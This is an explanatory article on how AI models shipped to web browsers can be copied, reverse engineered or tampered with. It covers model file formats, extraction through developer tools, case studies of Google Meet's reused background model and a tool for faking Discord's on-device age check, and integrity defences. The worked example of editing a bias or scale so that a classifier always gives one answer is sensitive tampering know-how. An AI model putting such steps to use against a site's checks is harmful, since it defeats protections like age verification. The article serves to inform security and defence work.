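# Theft and reverse engineering of AI models that run in web browsers, and how far obfuscation protects them

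## How an AI model runs inside a web page

A website that uses AI usually keeps the model on a server. The visitor's browser sends text or a picture to the server, which computes an answer and sends it back. A site can also send the model to the browser, which runs it on the visitor's own processor. Developers do this for speech recognition, object detection, image upscaling and, more recently, small chatbots.

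When a model runs in a visitor's browser, the visitor has received the model and may be able to copy, study or change it. One common defense is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program or model so that it gives the same results but is harder to read. How well obfuscation protects a model depends partly on what the browser receives.

A trained model has two parts, its weights and its computation graph. The weights are the numbers it learned in training, often millions or billions of them, and they hold most of its value. The computation graph specifies which operators the model applies, in what order and to which data. An operator is one mathematical step, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. To run the model, a web page also needs a runtime, a library such as TensorFlow.js or ONNX Runtime Web that loads the model file and carries out the operators.

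### One prediction from start to finish

Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, describe a complete case. They took Delphi 2M, a model that predicts which illnesses a person will get next and at what age, and moved it into a web page. (Theirs is a proof of concept, trained on a small set of synthetic patient records.)

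When someone uses the page, its script calls the runtime, which fetches the model file and sets up a session. The user enters a medical history, and the script converts the diagnoses and ages into tensors, which are arrays of numbers with the shape and data type that the model requires. The runtime then runs the operations in the graph and returns one number, called a logit, for each event that could come next.

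A list of logits is still no use to a patient. For each possible event the script draws a random waiting time

t = −e^(−logit) · ln(u)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The average wait is e^(−logit), so a high logit means that the illness tends to come soon. The script picks the event with the shortest wait, adds that time to the patient's age, appends the event to the history and runs the model again. It stops when the event is "Death" or when the simulated patient passes 85.

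Much of the application sits outside the model file. Duarte and colleagues had to work out the conversion steps from the original Python code before the model was usable in a browser. Jason Mayes divided a browser AI system into preprocessing, model and postprocessing in *Protecting ML models*, a discussion that dontcallmedom opened in 2020 for a workshop of the W3C, the consortium that sets web standards. Mayes argued that a company may want to protect all three parts.

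### What the files contain

TensorFlow.js splits a model into a text file called model.json and a set of binary weight files. According to TensorFlow, model.json holds the graph and a manifest that lists the weight files. The page's script passes the runtime only the address of model.json. The runtime fetches that file and requests the weight files listed in the manifest, and the browser can cache all of them for the next visit. In TensorFlow's example, the image classifier MobileNet v2 becomes model.json plus five weight files. Fisher (2020), in *How to self-host a TensorFlow.js model*, counted 23 weight files for a different model. Fisher could find no specification for this variant of the format, but could understand the manifest without one.

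ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open standard for moving models between programming frameworks. Its specification defines a graph as a list of nodes without cycles, sorted so that each node comes after the nodes whose results it needs. Each node lists the operator it calls, its inputs, its outputs and any constant settings. The weights are stored in named arrays of numbers called "initializers". Since each output name must be unique within a graph, a reader can trace any value back to the operator that produced it. The specification also encourages developers to add explanatory text to their graphs and recommends Netron, a free viewer, for exploring the files. These features suit a format designed for exchange, but they also make the model easy to inspect.

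TFLite puts a model into a single .tflite file. Google's *LiteRT for Web with LiteRT.js* explains how to run one in a page: load the runtime, fetch the file, choose a processor, pass in a tensor and read the output. The runtime can also list a model's inputs and outputs. LiteRT.js takes the same .tflite files that Google's runtime uses on phones, which is one reason experiments on phone apps are somewhat relevant to browsers.

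Language models often come in other formats, which differ in where they store the graph. A GGUF file holds weights and descriptive data, while the code of llama.cpp, the open-source program that reads it, describes the model architectures (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, *Llamas on the Web*, 2026). WebLLM, another browser engine, compiles each model into a few hundred small programs for the graphics processor. The newest format, from November 2026, is the .pte file of PyTorch's *ExecuTorch WebGPU* (2026), which developers export directly from PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. With any of these formats, the visitor's machine receives the weights and executable instructions for using them.

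### Where the arithmetic runs

Browsers can run a model's calculations in five ways. Plain JavaScript is the oldest and slowest. Google says it launched LiteRT.js in 2026 partly because TensorFlow.js's JavaScript code had weaker performance.

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a compact binary instruction format that browsers run at close to native speed. Developers write a runtime in a language such as C++ and compile it to WebAssembly, which runs on the CPU. ONNX Runtime's *The 'env' Flags and Session Options* lists WebAssembly as the default for ONNX Runtime Web.

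When a web page runs a model in WebAssembly, usually only the runtime is WebAssembly, and the page loads the model separately as a data file. ONNX Runtime Web and LiteRT.js both work this way, and each runtime is a public library that is identical on every site that uses it. Compiling the model itself into WebAssembly is an extra step. The two approaches are easy to confuse when someone claims that WebAssembly protects a model.

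WebGL and WebGPU let a web page compute on the graphics processor. WebGL is designed for drawing, so a runtime that uses it must store numbers as textures and express operators as shaders, the small programs that normally colour pixels. The fit is imperfect, and Microsoft's *ONNX Runtime Web* notes that WebGL supports only some ONNX operators, while WebAssembly supports them all. WebGPU handles general computation directly. *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers* (Beaufort, 2025) announced support in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari. Most language models that now run in web pages at a useful speed depend on WebGPU. For very light models, ONNX Runtime's *Using the WebGPU Execution Provider* still suggests WebAssembly.

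WebNN is the newest of the five. A script or library describes the graph to the browser through a builder interface, and the browser compiles it for the main processor, the graphics processor or a dedicated AI chip. According to WebNN Docs, libraries such as ONNX Runtime Web load and parse the model files. Sites can't rely on WebNN yet. W3C's *Updated Candidate Recommendation* invited comments on the draft standard until March 2026, and according to ONNX Runtime's *Operators Support Table*, Chrome and Edge users must switch on a flag to use it.

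The weights pass through several places on the way to the processor. In LlamaWeb, a system built by Levine and colleagues, the page downloads the weights to a private area of the browser's disk storage, then streams them into graphics memory through four one-megabyte buffers. Other engines first load a full copy into ordinary memory.

### Why developers choose the browser, and how large the models are

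PyTorch gives four reasons for running models in a web page: prompts and results stay on the user's device, there is no network delay, the application can work offline, and the developer spends less on servers. For example, a site that runs a chatbot on a server pays for every word it generates. If the site sends the model to the user's browser instead, it pays to deliver the file but "pays nothing per token" (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

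Duarte and colleagues ran their model in the browser mainly for privacy, since users would otherwise have to upload their medical histories. Running the model locally means that the page doesn't need to send this data anywhere, but the page's other scripts could still send it, so users still have to trust the site or inspect its traffic.

These advantages come with a risk of theft. In the thread that dontcallmedom opened, Mayes said that businesses using TensorFlow.js often ask for model protection, and that many companies keep their models on servers mainly because nobody can guarantee the models' security in a browser. If that is still true, the models that researchers find in web pages are a skewed sample that leaves out the most valuable ones.

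Size is the other limit. Levine and colleagues ran ten language models in browsers in 2026, with files from 0.23 GB to 3.11 GB. Song and colleagues ran models with up to 8 billion parameters (roughly the same as weights), the largest of which was 4.3 GB. That is a lot for a web page to download, and phones have stricter limits. Safari on an iPhone allows a tab less than 500 MB of memory.

Files this small depend on quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Many of the formats that Levine and colleagues use divide the weights into blocks and replace each weight x with a small integer

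q = round((x − μ) / s)

where s is a scale that the whole block shares and μ is an optional offset. To use the weight, the runtime computes s·q + μ, which is close to x but rarely equal to it. Llama 3.2 1B takes 2.48 GB with 16-bit weights and 0.81 GB in a format that uses roughly four bits. The rounding costs some accuracy, mostly in the smallest models, and nobody can reverse it from the file alone. So a thief who copies a quantized model gets what the visitors get, which is a little worse than the original on the owner's servers.

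The language models in these experiments, such as Llama and Qwen, are also poor targets for theft, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The models at risk are those that a company trained on data it collected itself or adapted from a public model using such data. Many of these are much smaller than the models behind chatbots.

### Models that belong to the browser

Some pages use a model supplied by the browser rather than the website. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome handles Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. The first time a page calls a function that needs the model, Chrome tests the graphics processor and, depending on the result, downloads a version with about 4 billion or about 2 billion parameters. Chrome also updates the model, and deletes it if disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session. Thurrott's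 *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* discusses reports that the model takes up to 4 GB on disk. Many devices don't meet the requirements, which according to Google's *The Prompt API* include 22 GB of free disk space and exclude phones. Once Chrome has installed the model, every page can use the same copy, as *You can finally use the new Prompt API* points out.

Levytam (2026) reports in *Opera Brings On-Device AI to Websites and Extensions on Mac* that Opera is also previewing local models, which websites can call if the user agrees to the download. The Web Models API proposal, *Models belong in every browser*, would let a page request a particular open-weight model by name, and the browser would keep one copy for all sites.

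A website that uses a model built into the browser has no weights of its own for anyone to steal. It sends the model a prompt and gets text back, much as it would from a server. Gemini Nano's weights are stored on the user's disk, but protecting them is Google's responsibility. The site can only use whatever model the browser offers, so this approach doesn't work for a company whose product is its own model.

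### Who attacks, and whom the browser protects

A threat model sets out what needs protection, who might attack it and what the attackers can already do. W3C publishes one for the web. Almost everything it aims to protect belongs to the user: personal data, passwords, browsing history, files and the device. The threats it lists come from malicious extensions and from malicious or hacked websites. The main defence is the sandbox, which keeps a page's code from reaching the operating system or the user's files.

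The sandbox protects the user from the page but leaves the page's model exposed to the user, who controls the machine and can open the browser's developer tools or install any other program. W3C assumes that such programs may be able to read the browser's files and memory. A browser could in principle hide things from its own user, but dontcallmedom warned that this conflicts with the browser's role of "acting on behalf of the end-user".

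A competitor might steal a model to avoid the cost of making it. Mayes roughly estimated in 2020 that collecting data for a specialised model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the total, with engineers and training, can reach millions. The quickest method is direct copying, which means taking the model itself from the device it runs on. The slower method is query-based extraction, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. It doesn't require seeing the model's weights, so it would work even if they were perfectly hidden. Query-based extraction also works against models on servers, but a server can count and limit the queries. When the model runs in the attacker's own browser, the attacker can make as many queries as the hardware can handle, and the site's operator may never find out.

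Another participant in the thread wondered whether a stolen model hurts its owner in the same way as a pirated film. People mostly watch a film once, and films earn much of their money in the first weeks. People use a model repeatedly, so its owner might have time to go to court. Mayes thought proving the theft would be slow and expensive enough to deter smaller companies from suing.

A user may want to change a model's result without caring about owning the model. For example, a site might estimate a visitor's age from a webcam picture, in the browser, before letting the visitor in, and a fifteen-year-old may want to pass as an adult. Tampering means changing a model, its inputs or its outputs so that the application acts on a false result. In this example, the fifteen-year-old could tamper simply by replacing the number that the model returns.

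If the site repeats the check on its server, an attacker gains nothing by changing the local result but can still use the local copy of the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. With these, the attacker can calculate a small alteration to the picture that changes the model's decision, then send the altered picture to the server. In a black-box attack, the attacker has to search for such an alteration using only the model's answers.

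The remaining attacker is a third party who compromises delivery so that other people's browsers run a changed model or runtime. This can be easier than breaking into the site. Google's setup instructions, for example, begin by loading the runtime from jsDelivr, a public delivery network, and give the site's own server as the alternative. The attacker can also use a malicious browser extension. Both the site and the visitor want to stop this attacker, and the browser's ordinary defences give some protection, since encrypted connections prevent changes in transit and a site can restrict where its scripts come from. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls a server that the site trusts.

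## How a browser model is copied or altered

A model has to reach the visitor's processor in a usable form. On the way it passes through the network response, the browser's storage, the page's calls into the runtime, and working memory or the graphics processor's buffers. The visitor controls the machine at all four points. If a site protects the model at one, someone who wants a copy can look at the next.

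### The network response

The network panel in a browser's developer tools lists the files a page receives, with their addresses, sizes and usually their contents. In *Privacy of loaded Frozen Model*, a post to a TensorFlow.js mailing list, Sigurdson (2018) asked whether a client could retrieve a model from a website. Loreto Parisi, another list member, replied that it was pretty easy and described testing examples by downloading their files through the network panel.

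Several common precautions don't stop a user from copying the model. HTTPS protects the files from eavesdroppers in transit, but the browser decrypts them on arrival. A login keeps strangers out, but if the browser can load a model, then in general the logged-in user can too, as David Soergel answered for the TensorFlow.js project in the same discussion. TensorFlow lets a page translate the names of the weight files into any addresses, so the manifest need not contain the real ones, but the panel lists the real ones as soon as the browser requests them. A link that works only once still delivers a complete copy.

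Splitting the model file into pieces protects it slightly better. In the thread that dontcallmedom opened, tidoust noted that web developers can make 3D assets harder to extract by splitting them and having the page join the pieces as it runs. A model's owner could do the same. This would inconvenience someone who only saves the downloaded files, but the page still has to join the pieces before it can use the model.

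### Browser storage

To help browsers cache a model, TensorFlow's converter splits the weights into 4 MB files. A page can also store a model in local storage or in IndexedDB, a database that the browser keeps for each site. According to TensorFlow's *Save and load models*, models stored in either one survive a page refresh, and IndexedDB tends to have room for larger objects. TensorFlow.js has a function that lists all the stored models and another that copies them between storage locations.

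Revoking access to a model doesn't work once a user's browser has stored the files. The user still has them after a link expires, an account lapses or the company deletes the model from its server. A site can tell the browser not to store the files, but it then has to send the whole model again on every visit, and the application stops working offline, which was one of the reasons for putting the model in the browser.

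### Calls into the runtime

If a site encrypts its model files, the downloads and cached copies become unreadable. But a public runtime accepts only its own formats, so the page's script has to decrypt the model before passing it to the runtime. For example, one loading function in TensorFlow.js takes the contents of model.json and a block of bytes holding the weights. Someone who records what the page passes to that function gets the model in its standard format without needing the key.

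Users can still copy a model after the browser has loaded it. TensorFlow gives each loaded model a save function, which is useful to developers who train or adjust models in the browser. The function can make the browser download the model as two files, one with the graph and one with the weights. Soergel wrote that users can "easily extract the model back to local files" from the browser's JavaScript console, and this function is one way to do it.

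The calls also carry prepared tensors into the model and raw scores out, so a person can compare the original picture with its tensor and work out much of the preprocessing. TensorFlow.js also returns intermediate results if the caller names an inner node of the graph as an output. This helps developers find bugs, but it also helps someone rebuilding a model check each layer of the copy against the original.

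A developer can make the calls harder to find by renaming everything in the page's script. Compiling the model and the runtime into one WebAssembly module goes further, because the script then never passes a model to the runtime. Sigurdson raised a similar idea in 2018, asking whether turning the model into machine code would at least make it very hard to reproduce. Soergel replied that models that need to stay confidential should be kept on a server.

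### Working memory and GPU buffers

While the model runs, the machine has to hold the weights in a form that the processor can read and multiply by, whatever form they had on disk or in transit.

In TensorFlow.js, one call copies a tensor's values into an ordinary array, even if they were on the graphics processor. Other engines may offer no such call, and WebGPU lets a program copy data out of a buffer only if the code that created the buffer set a flag allowing it. That code is part of the page, however, so the visitor can change it to set the flag. The visitor can also use another program to read the browser's memory.

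Memory is the least convenient of the four places to copy the model from. The arrays there may have lost their names, and a runtime may have rearranged them for speed, for instance by packing them into textures. The copier then has to find out which array belongs to which operator, which can be a lot of work for a large model with an unfamiliar runtime. Still, encryption, private file formats and compiled code all leave working weights in memory. A forum answer in *Loading Custom tfjs model on client side without exposing model weights* dismissed even an encrypted WebAssembly bundle as "more security through obscurity". To make those weights less useful to a copier, an owner would have to change the model itself, as model obfuscation does, or keep part of it off the device.

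### Turning bytes back into a model

It may seem that a binary weight file is hard to read without the owner's help. A toy model shows why it isn't. Suppose a page recognises handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Its model has a single layer with 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. For a picture x the model computes

z = xW + b

where W is a matrix of 784 × 10 = 7,840 weights and b is a list of 10 biases, which are constants that the model adds to the scores whatever the picture shows. The largest of the ten scores in z is the answer.

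In 32-bit floating-point format each number takes 4 bytes. W therefore takes 31,360 bytes and b takes 40, so the weight file is 31,400 bytes long. In TensorFlow.js format, the manifest in model.json would look like this:

```
"weightsManifest": [{
  "paths": ["group1-shard1of1.bin"],
  "weights": [
    {"name": "dense/kernel", "shape": [784, 10], "dtype": "float32"},
    {"name": "dense/bias",   "shape": [10],      "dtype": "float32"}
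  ]
}]
```

The type documentation, *Interface WeightsManifestEntry*, requires each entry to have a name, a shape and a data type. The entries contain no byte positions, because their order is enough to locate each entry's values. The converter's code, excerpted in Snyk's *How to use the tensorflowjs.quantization function in tensorflowjs*, starts at the beginning of the file. For each entry in turn, it reads as many values as the shape requires, then moves forward by the number of bytes read.

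For the toy file, the first entry requires 784 × 10 values of 4 bytes, so bytes 0 to 31,359 are W. The second requires 10 values, so bytes 31,360 to 31,399 are b. Inside W the rows follow one another, which means that the weight from input i to output j (counting both from zero) starts at byte

4 × (10i + j)

The weight that connects pixel 400 to the digit 7 starts at byte 4 × 4,007 = 16,028. If the four bytes there are 00 00 00 3F, the weight is 0.5.

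Reading the weights doesn't require writing a program. TensorFlow's documentation shows a call that takes the manifest and returns every tensor by name, followed by a line of code that multiplies and adds the tensors directly. A copier who only wants to use the model can skip this step and put model.json and the weight files in a folder on another server. Fisher, who wanted to host a public model, noted that a developer who copies only the JSON file can find the missing weight files by trial and error, because TensorFlow.js tries to request each one and the failed requests show which files are needed.

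The model's format partly determines what the copier can do next. The official TensorFlow.js converter can turn a model in the "layers" format back into a model for Keras, a Python library for training, and the copier can then continue training it on other data. The "graph" format runs faster but supports only inference, and the converter cannot turn it back into a Python model. This is only a small obstacle, because the copy includes the full graph and all the weights. Someone who understands the architecture can rebuild it in Python and copy the weights across.

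Removing the names wouldn't hide much in this example either. The file has 31,400 bytes, or 7,850 numbers of 4 bytes each. Anyone who watches the page run can see that the model takes 784 inputs and returns 10 outputs, and 7,850 matches a single layer with 784 × 10 weights and 10 biases. For a model with hundreds of layers, more structures would fit the file size, but the model's graph, which the runtime needs, would rule out most of them.

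### The same weights in 8 bits

Quantized weights can look like a kind of encoding. In TensorFlow.js's 8-bit format the stored integer q runs from 0 to 255, and the manifest entry gains a scale and an offset, called the minimum:

weight = q × scale + minimum

If the scale is 0.01 and the minimum is −1.28, a byte with the value 200 gives 200 × 0.01 − 1.28 = 0.72. This entry can represent weights from −1.28 to 1.27. W now takes 7,840 bytes, a quarter of its earlier size.

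A comment in the converter's code gives an example with three weights, 0, −0.1 and 1.2. The scale is their range divided by 255, which is about 0.0051, and the minimum is about −0.102. The converter stores the weights as 20, 0 and 255. Applying the rule gives back 0, −0.102 and 1.198, so the zero is exact and the other two are slightly off.

Other formats convert stored numbers differently. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* defines a value as the stored number minus a "zero point", multiplied by the scale. For weights the zero point is 0, so with a scale of 0.01 the weight 0.72 is stored as 72. Applying the TensorFlow.js rule to a TFLite file would give the wrong weights, but both rules are public. A site that uses a public runtime has to supply the scale, because the runtime uses it in the arithmetic.

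### Changing the answer

An attacker who knows where each number is stored can alter the model as easily as read it. To make the 32-bit toy model answer "3" to every picture, the attacker reads the bias for 3, adds 10,000 and writes it back. This bias is the fourth number in b, so it occupies bytes 31,372 to 31,375.

This works for every picture if the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the original weights and biases all lie between −1.28 and 1.27. Before the change, the weights can put one digit ahead of another by at most 784 × 2.55, or about 1,999, and the biases can add at most 2.55 to that. After the change, 3 therefore scores at least 7,998 higher than any other digit. If the page converts the scores into probabilities, the probability of 3 will round to 100%.

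At most four bytes have changed. The file is still 31,400 bytes long, and its graph, names and shapes are the same. TensorFlow has a "strict" loading option that raises an error if weights are missing or superfluous, but this file passes because it contains exactly the expected weights. The runtime can't detect that their values are wrong because it has no correct values to compare them with.

A developer who tries two different digits will notice a change this crude. Adding 2 instead of 10,000 would tip only the close cases towards 3, so the page might seem only slightly inaccurate. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate much more selective changes.

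If the biases are stored as 8-bit values, a single byte can't hold 10,000, but the attacker can edit the text file, model.json, instead. Changing the biases' scale there from 0.01 to 10,000 puts the digit that had the largest bias at least 10,000 ahead of the others (assuming no tie), so the model picks it every time. The binary file doesn't change, so a site that checks only the weight files would miss the edit.

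### One visitor's copy or everyone's

The consequences of such a change depend on who makes it. A visitor who edits the toy model in their own browser sees wrong digits on their own screen. This matters only if the site relies on the result, as with the age check that runs on a visitor's computer. The visitor can make the change at any of the four places, for example by editing the stored file or adding to the bias after the runtime has loaded it.

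If an outsider alters the same file on a delivery network, the model reads every digit as a three for each new visitor. The owner's server still has the correct model, and its logs look normal. These visitors have no reason to interfere with a check that protects them.

A malicious script that runs on the page even once can alter the model stored in IndexedDB, and the page may go on loading the altered copy after the owner has removed the script. The owner would also have to replace the stored models or test them again before use.

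### What an integrity hash can check

An encrypted connection would still deliver a file that an outsider had altered, because such connections "authenticate only the server, not the content", according to W3C's draft standard *Subresource Integrity* (2026). The standard's remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from all the bytes of a file. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

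The developer computes the hash of the correct file and writes it into the page. When the file arrives, the browser computes its hash and compares it with the one in the page. If they differ, the browser refuses the file and reports a network error. The page can then load the file from another server. Web Platform DX's *Subresource integrity* lists this feature as widely available since October 2020.

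Subresource Integrity, as developers normally use it, does not cover an AI model's files. The standard lets developers attach a hash to the HTML elements that load scripts and stylesheets, which covers the runtime if the page loads it that way. But the runtime then fetches model.json and the weight files itself, and these requests carry no hash unless the developer adds one. A script can attach a hash to a request for any kind of file, and *Request*, a page of browser documentation, gives an example with a picture. TensorFlow.js also lets a page supply its own function for fetching files, so a developer can write one that attaches the right hash to each request, including the one for model.json.

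The browser gives no warning if a site skips this step. A site can send an Integrity-Policy header, which makes the browser block files that come without a hash, but MDN's *Subresource Integrity* lists scripts and stylesheets as the only file types the header can cover. The browser's check also runs only when a file arrives, so it would miss the altered copy in IndexedDB.

A hash reveals that a model has been replaced only if the attacker can't change the hash too. When the model comes from a delivery network and the page containing the hash comes from the owner's server, an attacker who breaks into only the delivery network can't change the hash, but one who controls the owner's server can replace both. Signatures are one alternative, since the owner can keep the signing key on a different machine and doesn't need to publish a new hash for each update. According to Web Platform DX's *Signature-based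 resource integrity*, Chrome and Edge have checked signatures on scripts since autumn 2025, but Firefox and Safari do not.

A more ambitious proposal, WAICT, would require participating sites to enter their code in a public log. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) explains that the browser would reject any code from these sites that wasn't in the log, so an attacker would have to publish any altered code where researchers could inspect it. If the logged code contained the hashes of the model files, the log would cover the model too. Mozilla has put an early prototype in Firefox Nightly, its test browser, but users have to switch it on.

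None of this stops visitors from altering their own copies, because their own browsers do the checking. W3C's draft permits browsers to let users change the result of a check through preferences, bookmarklets or extensions. Users can also let the check succeed and then edit the bias in memory. The site's server receives no proof of whether the copy was altered. A hash doesn't prevent copying either, since the file that passes the check is the one the copier wants. The copier can even use the published hash to confirm that the copy is complete.

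## Cases and surveys of deployed models

Outsiders have taken at least one well-known model, from the video-meeting service Google Meet, out of a web page and built it into their own products. They left good records of where they got the file, what they thought the licence allowed and how well the copy ran.

### Google Meet's background model

In October 2020 Google described a Meet feature that blurs or replaces the room behind a speaker. A small model marks which pixels of each video frame belong to the person, and the page redraws the rest. According to *Background Features in Google Meet, Powered by Web ML* (Hou and Mullen, 2020), both steps happen in the browser, and the model runs on the visitor's CPU through TFLite and WebAssembly. The model has 193,000 parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the weights take up about 386,000 bytes of a file of roughly 400 KB.

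Google also published a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. It released the card under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute a work if they keep its notices.

A single command was enough to download Google Meet's model. A Japanese tutorial from about January 2021, *Custom Operation入りのtfliteを逆コンバートしてJSON化し標準OPへ置き換えたうえでtfliteを再生成する方法*, links to three versions of the model for different picture sizes and downloads the most detailed one from an address on Meet's own site, with no password or decryption. On the public issue tracker of TensorFlow.js, a Google project, developers discussed the file's licence and how to convert it.

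The only technical obstacle, probably unintended, was the model's last operator, a custom one that the standard TFLite runtime can't load, so the file failed with an error outside Google's software. The tutorial's writer opened the file in Netron, a free viewer, and saved that operator's weights. The writer then converted the file to readable text using TensorFlow's public description of the format and replaced the custom operator with two standard ones. Another developer, floe, kept the operator and added support for it from MediaPipe, Google's open-source framework for this kind of model, which was "quite easy to integrate". Model obfuscation deliberately introduces unfamiliar operators like this one. Both developers got past it, though they had public documentation or code to help them.

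#### Who used the copy

The best-known reuse is a browser demo called *Virtual Background* (Volcomix, 2021), whose repository dates from 7 January 2021. The developer chose to stay close to Google's design by compiling TFLite to WebAssembly and running the Meet model in it. According to the project page, the model card was first under Apache 2.0 but seemed to have moved to Google's general terms of service on 21 January 2021, and Volcomix was "not sure what it means for this demo". The repository keeps a copy of the older card.

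Jitsi Meet, an open-source competitor of Google Meet, used the model too. Its developers explained their position in a licence note, Ibarra Corretgé, in *fix(virtual-backgrounds) add segmentation model license information*. They had downloaded the files in early January, before the change, and so understood that the new terms did not cover them. (The note adds that they are not lawyers.)

Smaller projects also used the Meet model. It became the default in floe's *backscrub*, a Linux program that feeds an altered webcam picture to any video-call software. Dannadori's package, *Google meet person segmentation*, offered it to JavaScript developers in TensorFlow.js format. The package's installation notes later included a warning that the model files were temporarily unavailable and an instruction to "get them from web".

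None of these sources describes the reuse as theft, and on this evidence it would be wrong to call it that. The developers worked in the open, credited Google and pointed to a licence that allowed copying. It is unclear whether a licence printed on a model card also covers a file on Meet's servers, but the developers assumed that it did. Nothing in their accounts suggests that Google objected, and floe wrote that Google "has released" the model.

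The case does show that a later change of terms can do little about copies already taken. By 21 January several projects had copies, and Google had no technical means of recalling them. Jitsi may still be using its copy. Jitsi's *Virtual Backgrounds, take 2* (2026) describes a plan to replace its background feature, which still runs on a TFLite build from before MediaPipe's release, but it doesn't name the model file.

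#### How well the copy ran

Volcomix timed the demo from camera frame to finished picture in Chrome on a Pixel 3, a phone from 2018. It reached 31 frames per second with the version of the model that takes 256 × 144 pixel images, and 60 with the 160 × 96 version. Without SIMD, a WebAssembly feature that processes several numbers with one instruction, the speeds fell to 16 and 35.

Hou and Mullen reported that Google's own system ran at 70 frames per second on a 2018 MacBook Pro. The nearest figure for the copy is about 36 frames per second, for the same version of the model on a 2017 MacBook Pro. It comes from steveseguin's *Virtual Background*, a fork of the demo with an older description. The gap probably has little to do with the model. The older description's speeds for the Pixel 3 match Volcomix's later results without SIMD and with the simpler of two drawing methods. On the phone, adding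 SIMD and the better drawing method roughly doubled the speed. A similar gain on the laptop would have put the copy level with Google's system.

The copied Meet model also worked better than the open models these developers had used before. BodyPix, which Volcomix tried first, managed 11 frames per second on the phone and traced people less precisely. The program that floe wrote had used another open model, which kept two processor cores fully busy to produce 10 frames per second, and floe lists the switch to the Meet model as the fix. The developers got the benefit of Google's design and training work by downloading a 400 KB file.

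This seems to have done Google little harm, though a company whose only product was a background model would have had more to lose. On 16 February 2021, less than four weeks after the terms changed, Google issued a model card (Pisarchyk, Hou and Raveendran, 2021) for a similar model under Apache 2.0. Volcomix thought that the two models came from the same original. The newer one ran at 19 frames per second on the Pixel 3, against 31 for the Meet model, mainly because its input images are 256 × 256 pixels, nearly twice as many pixels per frame. MediaPipe now also offers a version for wide images and describes the model in Meet as a variant of that version.

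### An age check that runs on the user's device

Unlike the Meet developers, who wanted a working model, the developers of a tool in a February 2026 case wanted a false result and apparently had no use for the model.

On 9 February, the chat service Discord announced that it would soon give all users the settings it considers suitable for teenagers. Users who wanted adult content would have to show that they were adults, for instance with a video selfie. The company k-ID handles the checks, and platforms from Meta and Snap use it too. Belanger (2026) found, in the Ars Technica article *Discord faces backlash over age checks after data breach exposed 70,000 IDs*, that the part that estimates age from a face comes from Privately, a Swiss company whose models run "on the user device or user browser".

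Discord had a strong reason to keep face videos off its servers. In autumn 2025, hackers stole the government IDs of 70,000 Discord users from an outside company that had worked on age checks. If the age estimate runs on the user's device, there is no collection of face videos to steal. A k-ID spokesperson told Belanger that only a pass or fail result and some performance metrics without personal data leave the device.

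That month a group of developers published a tool meant to defeat the check. They described the data slightly differently from k-ID, as metadata about the face and about how the check went. The check has the same weakness under either description. The server receives only a short report produced by the user's own machine, not an image of the face, so it cannot distinguish a report that the model computed from a believable one that a person made up.

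Encrypting the report doesn't stop someone from faking it, because they control the machine that writes it. The server can make faking harder by rejecting implausible reports, but a plausible report still doesn't show whether a camera, a face or a model was involved.

The developers say that an earlier tool exploited the same weakness, and that k-ID's partner for face checks then changed the system, which broke the tool and made a new one much harder to write. They returned to the problem after Discord announced its worldwide rollout. If their account is right, the changes gave some protection for a while, until the wider rollout made the extra work worthwhile.

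This account comes from the tool's developers, and no established news outlet seems to have confirmed that it worked. Another tool from the same week, easily confused with this one, did get press attention. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* describes a program that lets users control a computer-generated man in their browser and show him to the check in place of their own face. The model runs normally, but its input is fake. Moving the model to a server would stop people from faking its output, but would not by itself stop them from faking its input in this way.

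Teenagers have found simpler ways to get past the age check by changing how their faces look. Belanger mentions a girl in Australia who passed with fake eyelashes, and a 13-year-old boy who scrunched up his face and was estimated to be over 30. Discord's head of product policy, Savannah Badalich, told The Verge that the company doesn't expect the tools to work perfectly but that it blocks workarounds quickly.

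Protection also depends on the type of device. In *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment of age assurance systems, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) concluded that many of these systems resist cheating only because most phones are closed, meaning that the maker limits what software the owner can install. On an open system, a user can bypass the camera and feed in forged video, or ignore a check that the device is supposed to enforce. They consider this a larger problem on desktop computers than on phones, so a check in a desktop browser is less protected.

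Discord delayed the worldwide rollout after the criticism. EFF, a digital rights group, recorded the delay on 25 February. Discord also began requiring its partners to estimate age from faces entirely on the user's device. This is good for privacy, but it commits Discord to the arrangement in which its server receives only a result.

Discord also reduced its reliance on the face check. It says that more than 90% of users will never have to verify their age, and that its own system judges age from signals such as the account's age, whether it has a payment method and how its owner uses the service. Discord holds much of that information on its servers, where users can't alter it by changing what runs in their browsers. It launched the revised system in September. *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks* (McConvey, 2026) reports that k-ID still checks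 the minority who need confirmation, and that Discord says some of the new methods require neither an ID nor a selfie.

Obfuscating the age model's weights or graph would have made little difference to the tool that generates fake reports. Its developers had to understand the message that the page sends, and obfuscating the model would not have changed that message. Obfuscating the page's code, which produces the message, might slow down such work.

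### Surveys of phone apps

Two cases are too few to show how common unprotected models are. The systematic counts come from phone apps, which are convenient to study because an app usually comes as one package that a program can unpack and search. None of the figures below come from browsers.

For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), Xu, Liu and colleagues wrote a tool that searches Android apps for model files and the code of known AI runtimes. They ran it on 16,500 of the most popular apps and found 211 that used deep learning. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%. They counted a model as obfuscated even if its developers had only removed the readable layer names, which leaves the weights and the order of the operators in place.

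*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether the protection worked. The study collected 46,753 apps from American and Chinese app stores and identified 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. In 41% of these, the models were unprotected, so anyone who unpacked the app could take them.

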